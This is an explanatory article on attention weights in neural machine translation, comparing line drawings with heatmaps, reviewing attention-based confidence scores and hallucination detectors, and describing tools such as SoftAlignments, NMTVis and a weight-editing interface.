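# Attention drawn as lines between source and target words: uses in translation, entailment and debugging, and their limits

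## How attention weights become lines between two word lists

Attention is a step in a neural network that lets the network take in information from other words, in unequal shares, while it processes one word. These shares, called attention weights, are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 for each word being processed. Researchers introduced attention to neural machine translation in 2014, and from the start they printed the weights as pictures, hoping to see which source words a model had used to produce each translated word.

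Attention weights can be drawn as lines between two lists of words, one list for each sentence, with thicker or darker lines for larger weights. This drawing is called the bipartite graph view, because a bipartite graph is a network in which every link joins a member of one set to a member of another. The heatmap, an older kind of picture, is a grid of shaded cells with a row for each word of one sentence and a column for each word of the other.

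Lines are appealing because they look like the links a language teacher might draw between a sentence and its translation, and nobody needs training to follow them. It is also easy to read too much into them, because the look of the picture depends on several choices that designers rarely state. Those choices are easier to understand after the arithmetic.

### From scores to weights

In an encoder-decoder translation model, the encoder reads the source sentence and the decoder writes the target sentence one word at a time. In early neural versions, the encoder compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and the decoder worked from that alone, so long sentences were translated less well. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this limit by keeping one vector for every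 source word and having the decoder compute a new mix of those vectors for each word it writes.

Call the encoder's vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, one per source position. The decoder carries a running state, a vector that reflects what it has written so far, and $s_{i-1}$ is that state just before it writes target word $i$. The model first computes a relevance score for every source position $j$:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)$$

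Here $a$ is a small neural network that takes in the two vectors and returns one number. It is trained with the rest of the model on pairs of translated sentences, solely to produce scores that lead to better translations. The training data has no labels showing which words correspond.

Scores can be of any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into shares:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

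The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the $n$ weights for target word $i$ sum to 1. The model then adds up the encoder's vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The decoder combines this summary $c_i$ with its own state and the previous target word to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. It picks a word, then computes new attention scores for the next one.

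Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, because an exponential is never zero. This matters for drawing, since every pair of words has some weight to show. *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016), an illustrated introduction, puts it as "we focus everywhere, just to different extents." The difference between two scores determines the ratio of their weights. For example, a difference of 2 makes one weight about seven times the other.

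Other models compute the score differently. Olah and Carter describe a decoder that produces a query vector and takes its dot product with each item, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Vig (2019) explains in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* that the Transformer, a later design that relies on attention throughout, also divides the dot product by the square root of the number of entries. Both then apply softmax, so their weights have the same form and can be drawn the same way.

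Attention weights exist to help the model translate, and displaying them is a by-product. Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a model trained on sentences of up to 50 words and raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 on an English-to-French news test.

When a model translates a sentence, its attention weights form a table with one row per target word and one column per source word. Row $i$ holds the weights that the model used while writing target word $i$. This table can be drawn as a weighted bipartite graph, with the target words as one set of points, the source words as another, and each cell as a link whose strength is the number in the cell. Each link joins a target word (the attending word) to a source word (the attended word). No link joins two words in the same set, because this kind of attention, called cross-attention, never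 compares them. The graph is complete because every possible link between the two sets has a weight above zero. Drawing the table as lines loses no information unless some of the lines are left out.

Bahdanau and colleagues also interpreted $\alpha_{ij}$ as the probability that target word $i$ translates source word $j$. The formulas do not enforce this natural interpretation, and a model could translate well with weights that fit it badly.

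### From heatmaps to lines

The first pictures of attention weights were heatmaps. Bahdanau and colleagues printed four, with the English source on the horizontal axis, the French translation on the vertical axis, and shades from black for 0 to white for 1. They chose three of the four sentences at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal because English and French word order is mostly the same. One exception was "European Economic Area", which French renders as "zone économique européenne". The model put its weight on "Area" while writing "zone", then moved back one English word at a time.

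Olah and Carter turned one of these heatmaps into an interactive diagram in September 2016. At about the same time, Nematus, a toolkit for training translation models, came with a drawing that joined source and target tokens with lines whose thickness showed the weights between them (a token is the unit a model reads, either a whole word or a piece of one). Rikters, Fishel and Bojar (2017) report in *Visualizing Neural Machine Translation Attention and Confidence* that the drawing was one fixed example, with no way to produce the same picture for another sentence. They reused parts of its code to build SoftAlignments, a free tool that draws the lines for any sentence for which a translation system can export its weights.

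In 2019 Vig sorted such tools into two groups, attention-matrix heatmaps and bipartite graph representations, which draw the weights as lines. His examples of heatmaps date from 2015 and 2016, and his examples of line drawings from 2017 and 2018. His own tool also draws lines, and it handles the many separate tables of weights that the Transformer computes for each input.

### One short sentence, line by line

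The user guide to SoftAlignments, *NMT Attention Alignment Visualizations*, prints a sample file that is small enough to draw by hand. The German source is "Obama empfängt Netanyahu". The model's vocabulary evidently had no entry for the second name, so the file splits it into four pieces, "Net@@ any@@ ah@@ u", where the two signs at the end of a piece mean that the word continues. The translation is "Obama welcomes Netanyahu". Both sentences also have an end mark, which gets a row or a column like any other token. Rounded to two places, the weights are these:

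| Target token | Obama | empfängt | Net@@ | any@@ | ah@@ | u | end mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| welcomes | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Netanyahu | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| end mark | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Column total | 0.74 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.12 |

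SoftAlignments would draw this example with the seven German tokens in a row at the top and the four English tokens in a row below. A thick line would connect the English "Obama" to the German "Obama" (0.72). Two thin lines would run from the English "Obama" up and to the right, one to "Net@@" (0.13) and one to the end mark at the far end of the row (0.10), and a hairline would run to "empfängt" (0.05). The other three links each weigh less than a thousandth, so their lines would be too faint to see.

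"Welcomes" has a thick line to "empfängt" (0.74) and a second, quite visible one to the end mark (0.21). The thickest line in the drawing (0.91) connects "Netanyahu" to "Net@@", while the remaining pieces of the name get less than 0.01 each. The English end mark connects to the German end mark (0.75), with thin lines to "ah@@" (0.10), "Net@@" (0.08) and "u" (0.04).

The pairs resemble dictionary entries: Obama to Obama, "welcomes" to "empfängt", and Netanyahu to the first piece of Netanyahu. However, a fifth of the weight for "welcomes" falls on a mark that has no meaning of its own, and the piece "any@@" receives only about 0.002 in total, although the model got the name right.

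The encoder's design probably explains both. In the model of Bahdanau and colleagues, one network reads the source sentence forwards, another reads it backwards, and the vector for each position joins the states of the two. Each vector therefore holds information about the whole sentence, especially the words nearby. If the model behind the sample file works the same way, the vector at "Net@@" already reflects the three pieces that follow it, and the vector at the end mark reflects everything before it. Each line in the drawing therefore leads to a position whose vector holds information about more than the word printed there, and a word without lines may still have shaped the translation through its neighbours' vectors.

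### What the designer decides

If line width is proportional to weight and a weight of 1 gets ten pixels, the main line from "Netanyahu" is nine pixels wide, the stray line from "welcomes" is two, and the link from "Netanyahu" to "any@@" would need a line six thousandths of a pixel wide. In *Weighted Graph Comparison Techniques for Brain Connectivity Analysis*, Alper, Bach and colleagues (2013) called thickness the most common way to show the weight of a link, but they used brightness because thick lines crowd a dense graph. They knew of no study that had compared the options. SoftAlignments varies both thickness and brightness, so its lines range from completely faint to very thick.

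Shade can mislead because translucent lines look darker where they overlap than either line does alone. Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, tested two-list drawings that used transparency to reduce clutter, and found that lines appeared lighter and smoother in denser networks. They suspected that this misled untrained readers. Length can also mislead, whichever style the designer picks, since a weak link to a distant word may cover as much of the page as a strong link to a near one.

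Most people want to see whole words, so the next step is to merge the pieces. For a split source word, the sensible rule is to add the weights of its pieces. The link from "Netanyahu" to the whole German name then comes to 0.92, and the row still sums to 1. Averaging the pieces would reduce that link to 0.23 and the row total to 0.31. For a split target word, the rows of its pieces should be averaged, because each row already sums to 1. Merging by these rules still changes the picture. The strongest line from the English end mark to any single piece of the name had a weight of 0.10, but the merged line has a weight of 0.22 and is drawn thicker. Merging also hides the fact that "Net@@" held nearly all the weight for "Netanyahu".

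Leaving out weak lines has the largest effect. The sample table has 28 cells, and a drawing of all of them is a tangle even for a three-word sentence. Here is what happens as the cutoff rises:

| Smallest weight drawn | Lines | Share of all weight | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| no cutoff | 28 | 100% | 126 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 92% | 6 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 83% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 78% | 0 |

At a cutoff of 0.25, every English token has exactly one line and the drawing is clean. It also suggests that the model looks up words one at a time, although more than a fifth of the weight went to words whose lines were removed. A reader who sees only this version cannot know that unless the designer prints the cutoff. Some tools have pruning built in, including Seq2Seq-Vis, a debugger for translation models.

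Pruning sometimes removes useful lines. Bahdanau and colleagues discuss the phrase "the man", which their model translated as "l'homme". The French word for "the" can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun that follows. While writing "l'", the model put weight on both "the" and "man". Drawing only the strongest line for each word would remove the link that accounts for the form of the article.

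Softmax normalises the weights leaving each target word so that they sum to 1, but it doesn't limit the total arriving at a source word. In the bottom row of the sample table, that total is 1.15 for "Net@@" and 0.05 for "u". A source word with a thick bundle of lines may therefore have contributed to several target words, while one with no visible lines may have contributed to none, or its information may have passed through a neighbouring word. Rikters and colleagues base part of their quality scores on these column totals.

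A designer could instead divide each column by its total, so that the weights reaching every source word sum to 1. The lines would then show which target words account for the attention a source word received. This can also exaggerate tiny weights. The four weights on "any@@" are all below 0.001, but the division turns them into 0.23, 0.18, 0.34 and 0.25, so a piece that received almost no attention ends up with four solid lines.

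Because the two directions differ, a reader who mixes up the lists will expect the wrong set of weights to sum to 1. There is no common convention for placing them. SoftAlignments puts the source on top in its line drawings, while Vig puts attending tokens on the left and attended tokens on the right. The rows are target tokens in the sample file but source tokens in the grids that SoftAlignments prints in a terminal.

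### Lines against shaded cells

A heatmap avoids several of these problems. Each weight has its own cell, so none covers another, and a row or column of near-zeros is as easy to find as a bright spot. Reordering doesn't add clutter either. The phrase "zone économique européenne" appears as three bright cells on the opposite diagonal, whereas a line drawing shows it as three strong links that all cross one another.

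Crossings multiply fast. Take any two target tokens and any two source tokens. Of the four lines among them, exactly one pair crosses, so a full drawing of $m$ target and $n$ source tokens has

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

crossings. That gives the 126 of the sample sentence. For a sentence of twenty tokens with a translation of the same length, plus end marks, it gives 44,100, from 441 lines. Nobody can read such a drawing without pruning it first.

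A heatmap doesn't directly link source and target words. To find out which source word "welcomes" drew on, the reader scans the word's row for the brightest cell, then follows that column to a label, keeping both in view. With lines, the reader follows the thickest one from "welcomes" to the source word. Researchers have measured whether lines make people more accurate at reading networks in general, mostly by comparing grids with node-link diagrams, in which points sit anywhere on the page and lines join them.

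Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004), in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, gave people seven tasks, such as finding a link between two points or the point with the most links. They used random networks of 20, 50 or 100 points at three levels of density. In keynote slides summarizing the results, Fekete (2014) wrote that node-link diagrams are preferable for small, sparse networks of about 20 points, and that grids are more readable for denser or larger ones, except when the task is to trace a path.

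Two larger online experiments had results more favourable to lines. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, recruited 557 people to explore a network of 258 cooking ingredients. On ten tasks about connections, people using the node-link diagram were more accurate than those using the matrix in five and less accurate in two. Ren, Marusich and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks*, tested 600 people on social networks of 20 and 50 members. People answered faster and more accurately with node-link diagrams, but the advantage was smaller in the larger network, and those using matrices steadily caught up in speed as they practised.

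Density probably accounts for most of the disagreement. The ingredient network had about four links per point, and the social networks had between one and one and a half. These networks were far sparser than most of those Ghoniem and colleagues used. Interactive highlighting is a weaker explanation, because participants in all three experiments had it.

Neither kind of network had weights, which attention drawings are meant to show. Alper and colleagues tested weighted networks, using brightness to show the weight. Their 11 participants compared two versions of a network laid over each other and were right 88.5% of the time with grids and 69.3% with node-link diagrams. Grids were more accurate on both sparse and dense networks, and the researchers recommended them for every graph that is not both small and sparse. But the group was small, the task was harder than reading a single table, and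 the doubled lines must have made the node-link diagrams harder to read.

Abdelaal and colleagues came closest to the attention case, since they tested the two-list layout itself. They split 150 people into three groups and gave each group one type of drawing. The shares of correct answers were as follows:

| Task | Grid | Two lists | Node-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the type of network (500 points) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
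| Count clusters (500 points) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Say which of two networks has more links (500 points) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Say whether a point has more incoming or outgoing links (50 points) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Two lists worked well for showing overall shape and for separating incoming from outgoing links. They ranked last wherever density mattered, because all the lines share the narrow space between the lists. The researchers also sorted the points to bring out structure and reduce clutter. Attention drawings lack this advantage, because sorting the words of a sentence that way would make it unreadable.

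None of these experiments used sentences, so applying their results to attention is an extrapolation. The sample sentence has 11 tokens, well inside the range where lines work fine. A pair of twenty-token sentences has 42 tokens with their end marks and, without pruning, more than ten links per token, which is in the range where grids did better. Node-link diagrams remained better only for tracing paths, which readers rarely need to do here because every path through a single attention table is one link long. Pruning brings a long sentence back to about one link per token, as sparse as the social networks for which lines did better, but with the drawbacks shown in the cutoff table above.

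In Vig's tool, the user can select a single token on screen and see only its lines. For "welcomes" that would leave seven lines with no crossings, so the designer would not have to discard any weights. This works for only one word at a time, however, and the grid is better for seeing the attention pattern across the whole sentence. SoftAlignments offers both views in the browser.

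## Spotting failed translations from the pattern of lines

Developers usually find a translation system's failures by comparing its output with human reference translations. References exist only for prepared test sets, so this doesn't work on arbitrary text. SoftAlignments, the line-drawing tool of Rikters and colleagues, doesn't need references. It computes four scores from each sentence's attention weights and lets developers sort a whole test set by any score and jump to the suspicious sentences.

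### Three patterns

According to Rikters and colleagues, most lines in a normal translation are thick, with some thinner ones in between. If every word connects to every other word, or nearly all target words connect to one source word, the output probably has little to do with the source. Thick lines that run straight down, one from each source word, suggest that the system copied the sentence instead of translating it.

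They illustrate this with three bad outputs. A Latvian sentence reports 71 traffic accidents in 24 hours, with 16 people injured, but the English output is about the EU and its "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue". An English headline says that Mahaj Brown, aged 6, survived a shooting in Philadelphia, and the Latvian output means roughly "'it is one of the main ones that is', he said". The third headline, "Kepler measures spin rates of stars in Pleiades cluster", should have become Latvian but came back in English, word for word. The tool shows its scores as percentages, with 100% as the best:

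| Source sentence | Confidence | Coverage | Output focus | Input focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 18.11% | 44.49% | 67.41% | 79.58% |
| Philadelphia shooting | 27.33% | 94.81% | 75.9% | 72.9% |
| Kepler | 95.44% | 100.0% | 98.84% | 98.85% |

A developer who sorts by confidence will find the first two near the bottom of the list and the copied headline near the top, so both ends need checking.

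### The four scores

Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the weight that target token $i$ gives to source token $j$, as before, and let $J$ be the number of source tokens. The coverage deviation penalty (CDP) uses the total weight that each source token receives:

$$\text{CDP} = -\frac{1}{J} \sum_{j} \log\left(1 + \Big(1 - \sum_{i} \alpha_{ij}\Big)^2\right)$$

A source token whose total attention is exactly 1 adds nothing to the penalty. The penalty grows as the total falls below 1, which may mean the translation skipped the word, or rises above 1, which may mean it used the word too often.

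The two absentmindedness penalties measure scatter, using entropy:

$$\text{AP}_{out} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij} \qquad \text{AP}_{in} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j} \sum_{i} \beta_{ij} \log \beta_{ij}$$

$\text{AP}_{out}$ penalizes target tokens that spread their weight over many source tokens. $\text{AP}_{in}$ penalizes source tokens whose lines spread to many target tokens. Here $\beta_{ij}$ is the weight after dividing each source token's column by its total. $L$ is the length of either the source or the target sentence, and published descriptions of the tool differ on which. The original formulas also have a minus sign in front, which would make both penalties positive. That must be a mistake, because the raw scores that *Confidence through Attention* (Rikters and Fishel, 2017) reports for the traffic sentence are negative.

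Confidence is the sum of the three:

$$\text{confidence} = \text{CDP} + \text{AP}_{out} + \text{AP}_{in}$$

For the traffic sentence, that is $-0.900 - 2.809 - 2.137 = -5.846$. The tool turns each raw score $X$ into a percentage with $e^{-C X^2}$, where $C$ is 1 for CDP and 0.05 for the other scores. Rikters and colleagues chose these constants because they spread the percentages over the whole range on their own test sets. A confidence of 18% is therefore a position on a scale, not an 18% chance that the translation is right.

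### Where the scores go wrong

The "Obama" sentence from the previous section is a correct translation, so it should do well on coverage. Its CDP works out as follows:

| Source token | Total weight received | Penalty before averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| empfängt | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Net@@ | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| any@@ | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| ah@@ | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| u | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| end mark | 1.12 | 0.02 |

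The penalties add up to 2.04, which divided by seven tokens gives a CDP of about −0.29. The tool would show this as 92%. About 94% of the penalty comes from "any@@", "ah@@" and "u", the later pieces of a name that the model translated correctly. If the four pieces counted as one word, CDP would be −0.05 and the tool would show 99.7%. The piece "any@@" also scores badly on $\text{AP}_{in}$. After the division by column totals, its tiny weights are almost even, with an entropy of 1.36 against a maximum of 1.39.

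The failed translation of the Philadelphia headline scores 94.81% on coverage, higher than the correct translation of the "Obama" sentence. If a sentence and its translation have the same length and every target token spreads its attention evenly over the source tokens, each source token receives a total weight of exactly 1 and coverage is perfect. Only the absentmindedness penalties can detect a failure with attention spread this way.

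These scores are less useful when all the lines lead to one source word. If ten target tokens each give practically all their weight to the same one of ten source tokens, $\text{AP}_{out}$ is close to 0, the best possible value. CDP is about −1.06, or 32%, so the low coverage score does indicate a problem. But the combined confidence is between 57% and 92%, depending on how the tiny remaining weight is distributed, so sorting by confidence could easily miss such a sentence.

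None of the scores considers the words themselves, so translations are not penalized for copying the source. Rikters (2018) wrote in *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* that this "consistently misleads users" looking for the best examples in a test set. He added a penalty based on the longest stretch of text that the source and the output share. It applies only above a similarity of 0.3 and is milder for short sentences, since a correct translation of "Thanks Barack Obama" shares two of its three words with the source. The penalty lowered the Kepler headline's score from 95.44% to 25.02%.

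Rikters also gives advice for debugging. Short sentences with any score under 30% are often worth checking. If a sentence of ten or more words shares half its text with the source, the system may have left part or all of it untranslated. When whole sentences come back untranslated, Rikters recommends searching the training data for pairs whose two sides are identical and removing them.

### Do the scores predict quality?

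The paper that introduced SoftAlignments doesn't report how well its scores correlate with human judgments of quality, but Rikters and Fishel tested this. They translated 200 random sentences in each direction between English and Latvian with two systems, and native Latvian speakers rated the two versions side by side. The researchers then counted how often people preferred the version with the higher confidence score. Kendall's tau, which is the number of agreements minus disagreements divided by the number of pairs, was 0.086 into Latvian and −0.153 into English. This means the version with the higher score was the preferred one about 54% of the time into Latvian and 42% into English, the latter being below the 50% expected by chance.

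Rikters and Fishel suspected that the score underrates translations that don't follow the source word by word. Their example, a sentence about a man who had recently moved to San Francisco and died, got a high rating from people but a low score. However, the translation leaves out two facts in the reference, that he was a chef and that someone found him in the stairwell of a mall, so the low score may have been fair.

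They also used confidence to filter machine-translated training data, keeping the better-scoring half. For Latvian to English, a system trained on the filtered data reached 14.83 BLEU on the test set, compared with 13.81 with all the data. For English to Latvian, filtering lowered the score from 13.50 to 12.76.

Kuznecov's (2018) master's thesis, *A Visual Analytics Approach for Explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, had more encouraging results. He translated 1,000 medical sentences from German to English and compared the confidence scores with CharacTER, an error measure based on the character edits needed to reach a reference translation. The correlation was −0.46, so translations with higher confidence tended to have fewer errors. He counted 179 translations (18%) as bad. A quarter of these were among the 75 sentences with the lowest confidence, so about 60% of those 75 were bad. But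 a reader would have to go through just over half the document to find three quarters of the bad translations.

The two tests made different comparisons, which may explain the gap. Kuznecov compared different sentences translated by one system, and a hard sentence can produce both scattered attention and a poor translation. Rikters and Fishel compared two systems on the same sentence. Confidence seems more useful for deciding which sentences to check than for choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

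Later work on Transformers, which have many tables of weights per sentence, found a weaker signal. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva and colleagues (2020) compared attention entropy with professional translators' ratings of 1,000 sentences in each of six language pairs. Entropy averaged over all the tables correlated with quality at 0.09 to 0.38. The probability that the model assigned to its own translation, which is just as easy to obtain, correlated more strongly in every pair, at 0.21 to 0.65. The best table for each pair beat that probability only for English to German, and a developer would need human ratings to identify that table.

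Mishra (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation*, studied attention entropy in mT5, a pre-trained multilingual model, on English-to-German translation. From the smallest of three model sizes to the largest, average entropy fell from 0.320 to 0.273 while BLEU rose from 15.8 to 19.6. Larger models differ in much more than their attention, so comparing three sizes gives little evidence of whether focused (low-entropy) attention marks a good translation. Mishra found no strong trend between entropy and METEOR, another quality measure, and gave no correlation coefficient.

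### Hallucinated translations

Attention is more informative about the worst failures. A hallucinated translation is detached from its source, like the sentence about the EU. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that flags translations whose attention is unusually far from that seen in good translations, instead of searching for particular patterns.

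*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) examined 3,414 German-to-English translations that people had labelled for hallucinations. It measured concentration as the distance between a target token's attention weights and a perfectly even spread. Attention was more concentrated in the 324 hallucinated translations (0.296 on average) than in the 2,882 correct ones (0.249), and it moved less from one target word to the next (0.082 against 0.124). In a drawing, a typical hallucination from this model would therefore have many lines leading to the same few source words rather than a tangle. The combined confidence score also handles this pattern badly.

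Onyshchuk and colleagues report detection performance as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation without that fault. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Type of hallucination | Concentration | Returning to the same source token | Distance from good translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached from the source | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
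| Strongly detached | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Repetitions | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

Fully detached output is easy to detect because the same source token gets the most weight at nearly every step. On repetitions, the two detectors based on this pattern perform close to chance, and only the comparison with good translations works reasonably well. Results also depend on the layer. In the last of the model's six layers, concentration did worse than chance on both strongly detached output and repetitions.

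It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which now do much translation. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites earlier research in which these models' hallucinations were mostly output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. Attention signals can also link tokens within the output. In its translation examples, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) plots the weight each generated token gives to the token just before it. A drawing of source against target would not show that link.

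### NMTVis, a tool for translators

SoftAlignments helps developers find bad output but offers no way to fix it. NMTVis is for people who have to deliver a correct translation of a long document. Kuznecov built it for his thesis, and Munz, Väth and colleagues (2021) extended it in *Visual-Interactive Neural Machine Translation*.

The user uploads a document, and the system translates it and draws each sentence as a line across several vertical axes. Each axis shows one measure, such as the confidence score of Rikters and colleagues, a coverage penalty, sentence length or the number of specialist terms. The user can mark ranges on the axes to keep only certain sentences, such as long ones with low confidence. When the user opens a sentence, the system shows its attention lines, except the weakest, and a tree of possible translations.

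The tree comes from beam search, which builds a translation word by word while keeping the few most probable partial versions. Versions that start the same way share a branch, and colour shows the probability of each word. The user can click on a word to see alternatives or type a new one. The system then keeps everything up to that point and retranslates the rest, so a user can't replace one word and leave the words after it alone.

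Munz and colleagues tried the system on the German Wikipedia article about machine translation. In one sentence, the Transformer skipped "zweisprachigen" ("bilingual"), and the attention lines to that word were very faint. The English was fluent without it, so a reader could easily have missed the omission. Faint lines are only a hint, though, as the case of "any@@" shows. In another case, the heading "Beispiele" became "Examples" twice, and the correct version appeared in the tree only after the user raised the number of candidates to four.

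Researchers can also retrain the model on corrections. The article uses the abbreviation "MÜ" for machine translation 29 times, and the system never rendered it as "MT". After the researchers corrected fewer than five cases and retrained the model, it got all or almost all of them right. Kuznecov tested which sentences are best to correct first by feeding the model reference translations as if a user had typed them. Starting with sentences full of specialist terms raised BLEU by up to 2.12 points, compared with up to 1.52 for a random order and only 1.06 for starting with the lowest-confidence sentences. The sentences most in need of correction were therefore not the most useful for training.

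For the user study, Kuznecov sent participants a link to an early version of NMTVis, loaded with a 92-sentence German article on autonomous driving. He asked them to find faulty translations, explore the alternatives and correct the errors, for as long as they liked, and then to fill in a questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 7. Fifteen people took part, most of them language-processing or visualization researchers and students at the University of Stuttgart. Munz and colleagues report results for 11 participants, six visualization experts and five language-processing experts, who appear to be a subset of the same group. Their mean ratings were:

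| Part of the system | Effectiveness | Clarity of the visualization | Ease of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality measures | 5.9 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Specialist terms | 4.4 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Beam search tree | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Attention lines | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

The averages for all 15 are within 0.2 points of these, except for the tree's interaction score, which is 5.0. Two people rated interaction with the tree 1 and 2, two others gave it a 7, and several found long sentences hard to handle because the tree didn't fit on the screen. The 11 participants rated the system's effectiveness at 5.6 for documents of more than 100 sentences and 4.5 for documents of up to 20.

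These are opinions from colleagues and students, and Munz, Väth and colleagues (2022), in *Visualization-based improvement of neural machine translation*, call the study preliminary. Kuznecov considered timing people against a baseline system but decided it would take too long. The study therefore doesn't show whether the attention lines helped anyone find more errors or work faster.

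## Changing the weights of a translation model by hand

Attention lines show which weights a model used, but not whether other weights would have led to a different translation. To find out, someone has to change the weights and see whether the output changes. *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2017) presents a tool for doing this, built at the South Korean internet company NAVER.

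The tool is a web page connected to a server that runs the translation model, so users see the effect of a change right away. Lee and colleagues connected it to an English-to-Korean system from Papago, NAVER's public translation service. For German to English, they used pre-trained models for Nematus, the toolkit whose line drawing Rikters and colleagues had reused.

Users can view the attention weights as a table, with a number and a shade of green in each cell, or as a graph whose lines are redder for larger weights. Lee and colleagues recommend the table for detail and the graph for long sentences, because they consider the graph more concise. They didn't test this on readers. Both views contain the same links, so the graph can be more concise only if the weak lines are too faint to notice.

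A third view shows the beam search as a tree, much like the one in the later NMTVis. Users can click on a word that the search discarded and have the system continue from there.

### Replacing the weights

Lee and colleagues changed the decoder so that it also accepts attention weights from outside. The user picks a position in the translation and drags a circle along a bar to raise or lower the weight of a source token. With the user's weights $w'_j$ in place of the model's own, the decoder forms a new summary

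$$c' = \sum_{j} w'_j h_j$$

and recomputes the probability of every word in its vocabulary. The encoder's vectors $h_j$, the decoder's state and the trained parameters all stay the same, so any change in the probabilities at that position must come from the weights.

The main example is the sentence "As a bass player, he is known for his highly distinctive tone and phrasing." Korean has different words for a tone of voice ("어조") and the tone of an instrument, or timbre ("음색"). With high weights on "highly" and "tone", the model ranked the word for tone of voice higher, which is wrong here. When the user moved weight to "distinctive", the model ranked the word for timbre higher.

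A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only two source tokens, with the vectors $(3, 1)$ for "tone" and $(1, 3)$ for "distinctive", and only two possible output words. The first entry of the summary is the score for "tone of voice", the second is the score for "timbre", and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. If the model's own weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the summary is

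$$0.8 \times (3, 1) + 0.2 \times (1, 3) = (2.6, 1.4)$$

and "tone of voice" wins with a probability of 0.77. Swapping the two weights gives $(1.4, 2.6)$, and now "timbre" has the 0.77.

In the real example, it is less clear why "distinctive" helps, since voices can be distinctive too. The vector at that position probably also holds information about the surrounding words, perhaps including "bass player". The edit therefore shows that this vector favours "timbre", but not that the word "distinctive" determined the meaning.

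Translation models don't usually resolve ambiguity by moving attention to context words. *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2018) examined how two German-to-English models translated ambiguous nouns and found that they put more attention on the noun itself, contrary to what Tang and colleagues had expected. In the older type of model, ambiguous nouns received an average weight of 0.63, compared with 0.48 for all whole-word tokens. In a Transformer the figures were 0.74 and 0.57. Most of the gap exists because nouns in general get more weight (0.62 and 0.69), but ambiguous nouns didn't get less than other nouns. Translations were also more often correct when the noun had more weight. Tang and colleagues concluded that the encoder had already put the necessary context into the noun's vector. In the "tone" example the encoder apparently failed to do this, and the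 user compensated by changing the weights by hand.

Other tools offer similar editing, including *Seq2Seq-Vis* (2018) for translation and a later one for entailment models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### How often an edit changes the word

Lee and colleagues offer examples and no measured evaluation, so their paper doesn't show how often changing the weights changes the word. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this for a German-to-English model of the older type. They replaced the weights for one output token at a time, without letting the change affect later tokens, and checked whether the model still produced the same word. They counted function words, such as "the" and "is", separately from content words:

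| Replacement weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with the largest weight moved elsewhere | 33% | 6% |
| Equal for all source tokens | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Everything on the token with the largest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Largest weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% |

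In one case the model put most of its weight on "verfügbar" while correctly translating it as "accessible". When Moradi and colleagues removed all the weight from "verfügbar" and gave the most to "alle" ("everyone"), the model still wrote "accessible". Most content words were not like this one. About four in five changed under all three of the first replacements, although a wider search might have found weights that preserved more of them. Function words depend more on the words already written, and the end mark stayed the same under at least one of the three replacements 94% of the time.

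The last row shows that the exact distribution of the smaller weights made no difference to 86% of the words, so a drawing pruned to the strongest line often leaves out little that affected the choice of word.

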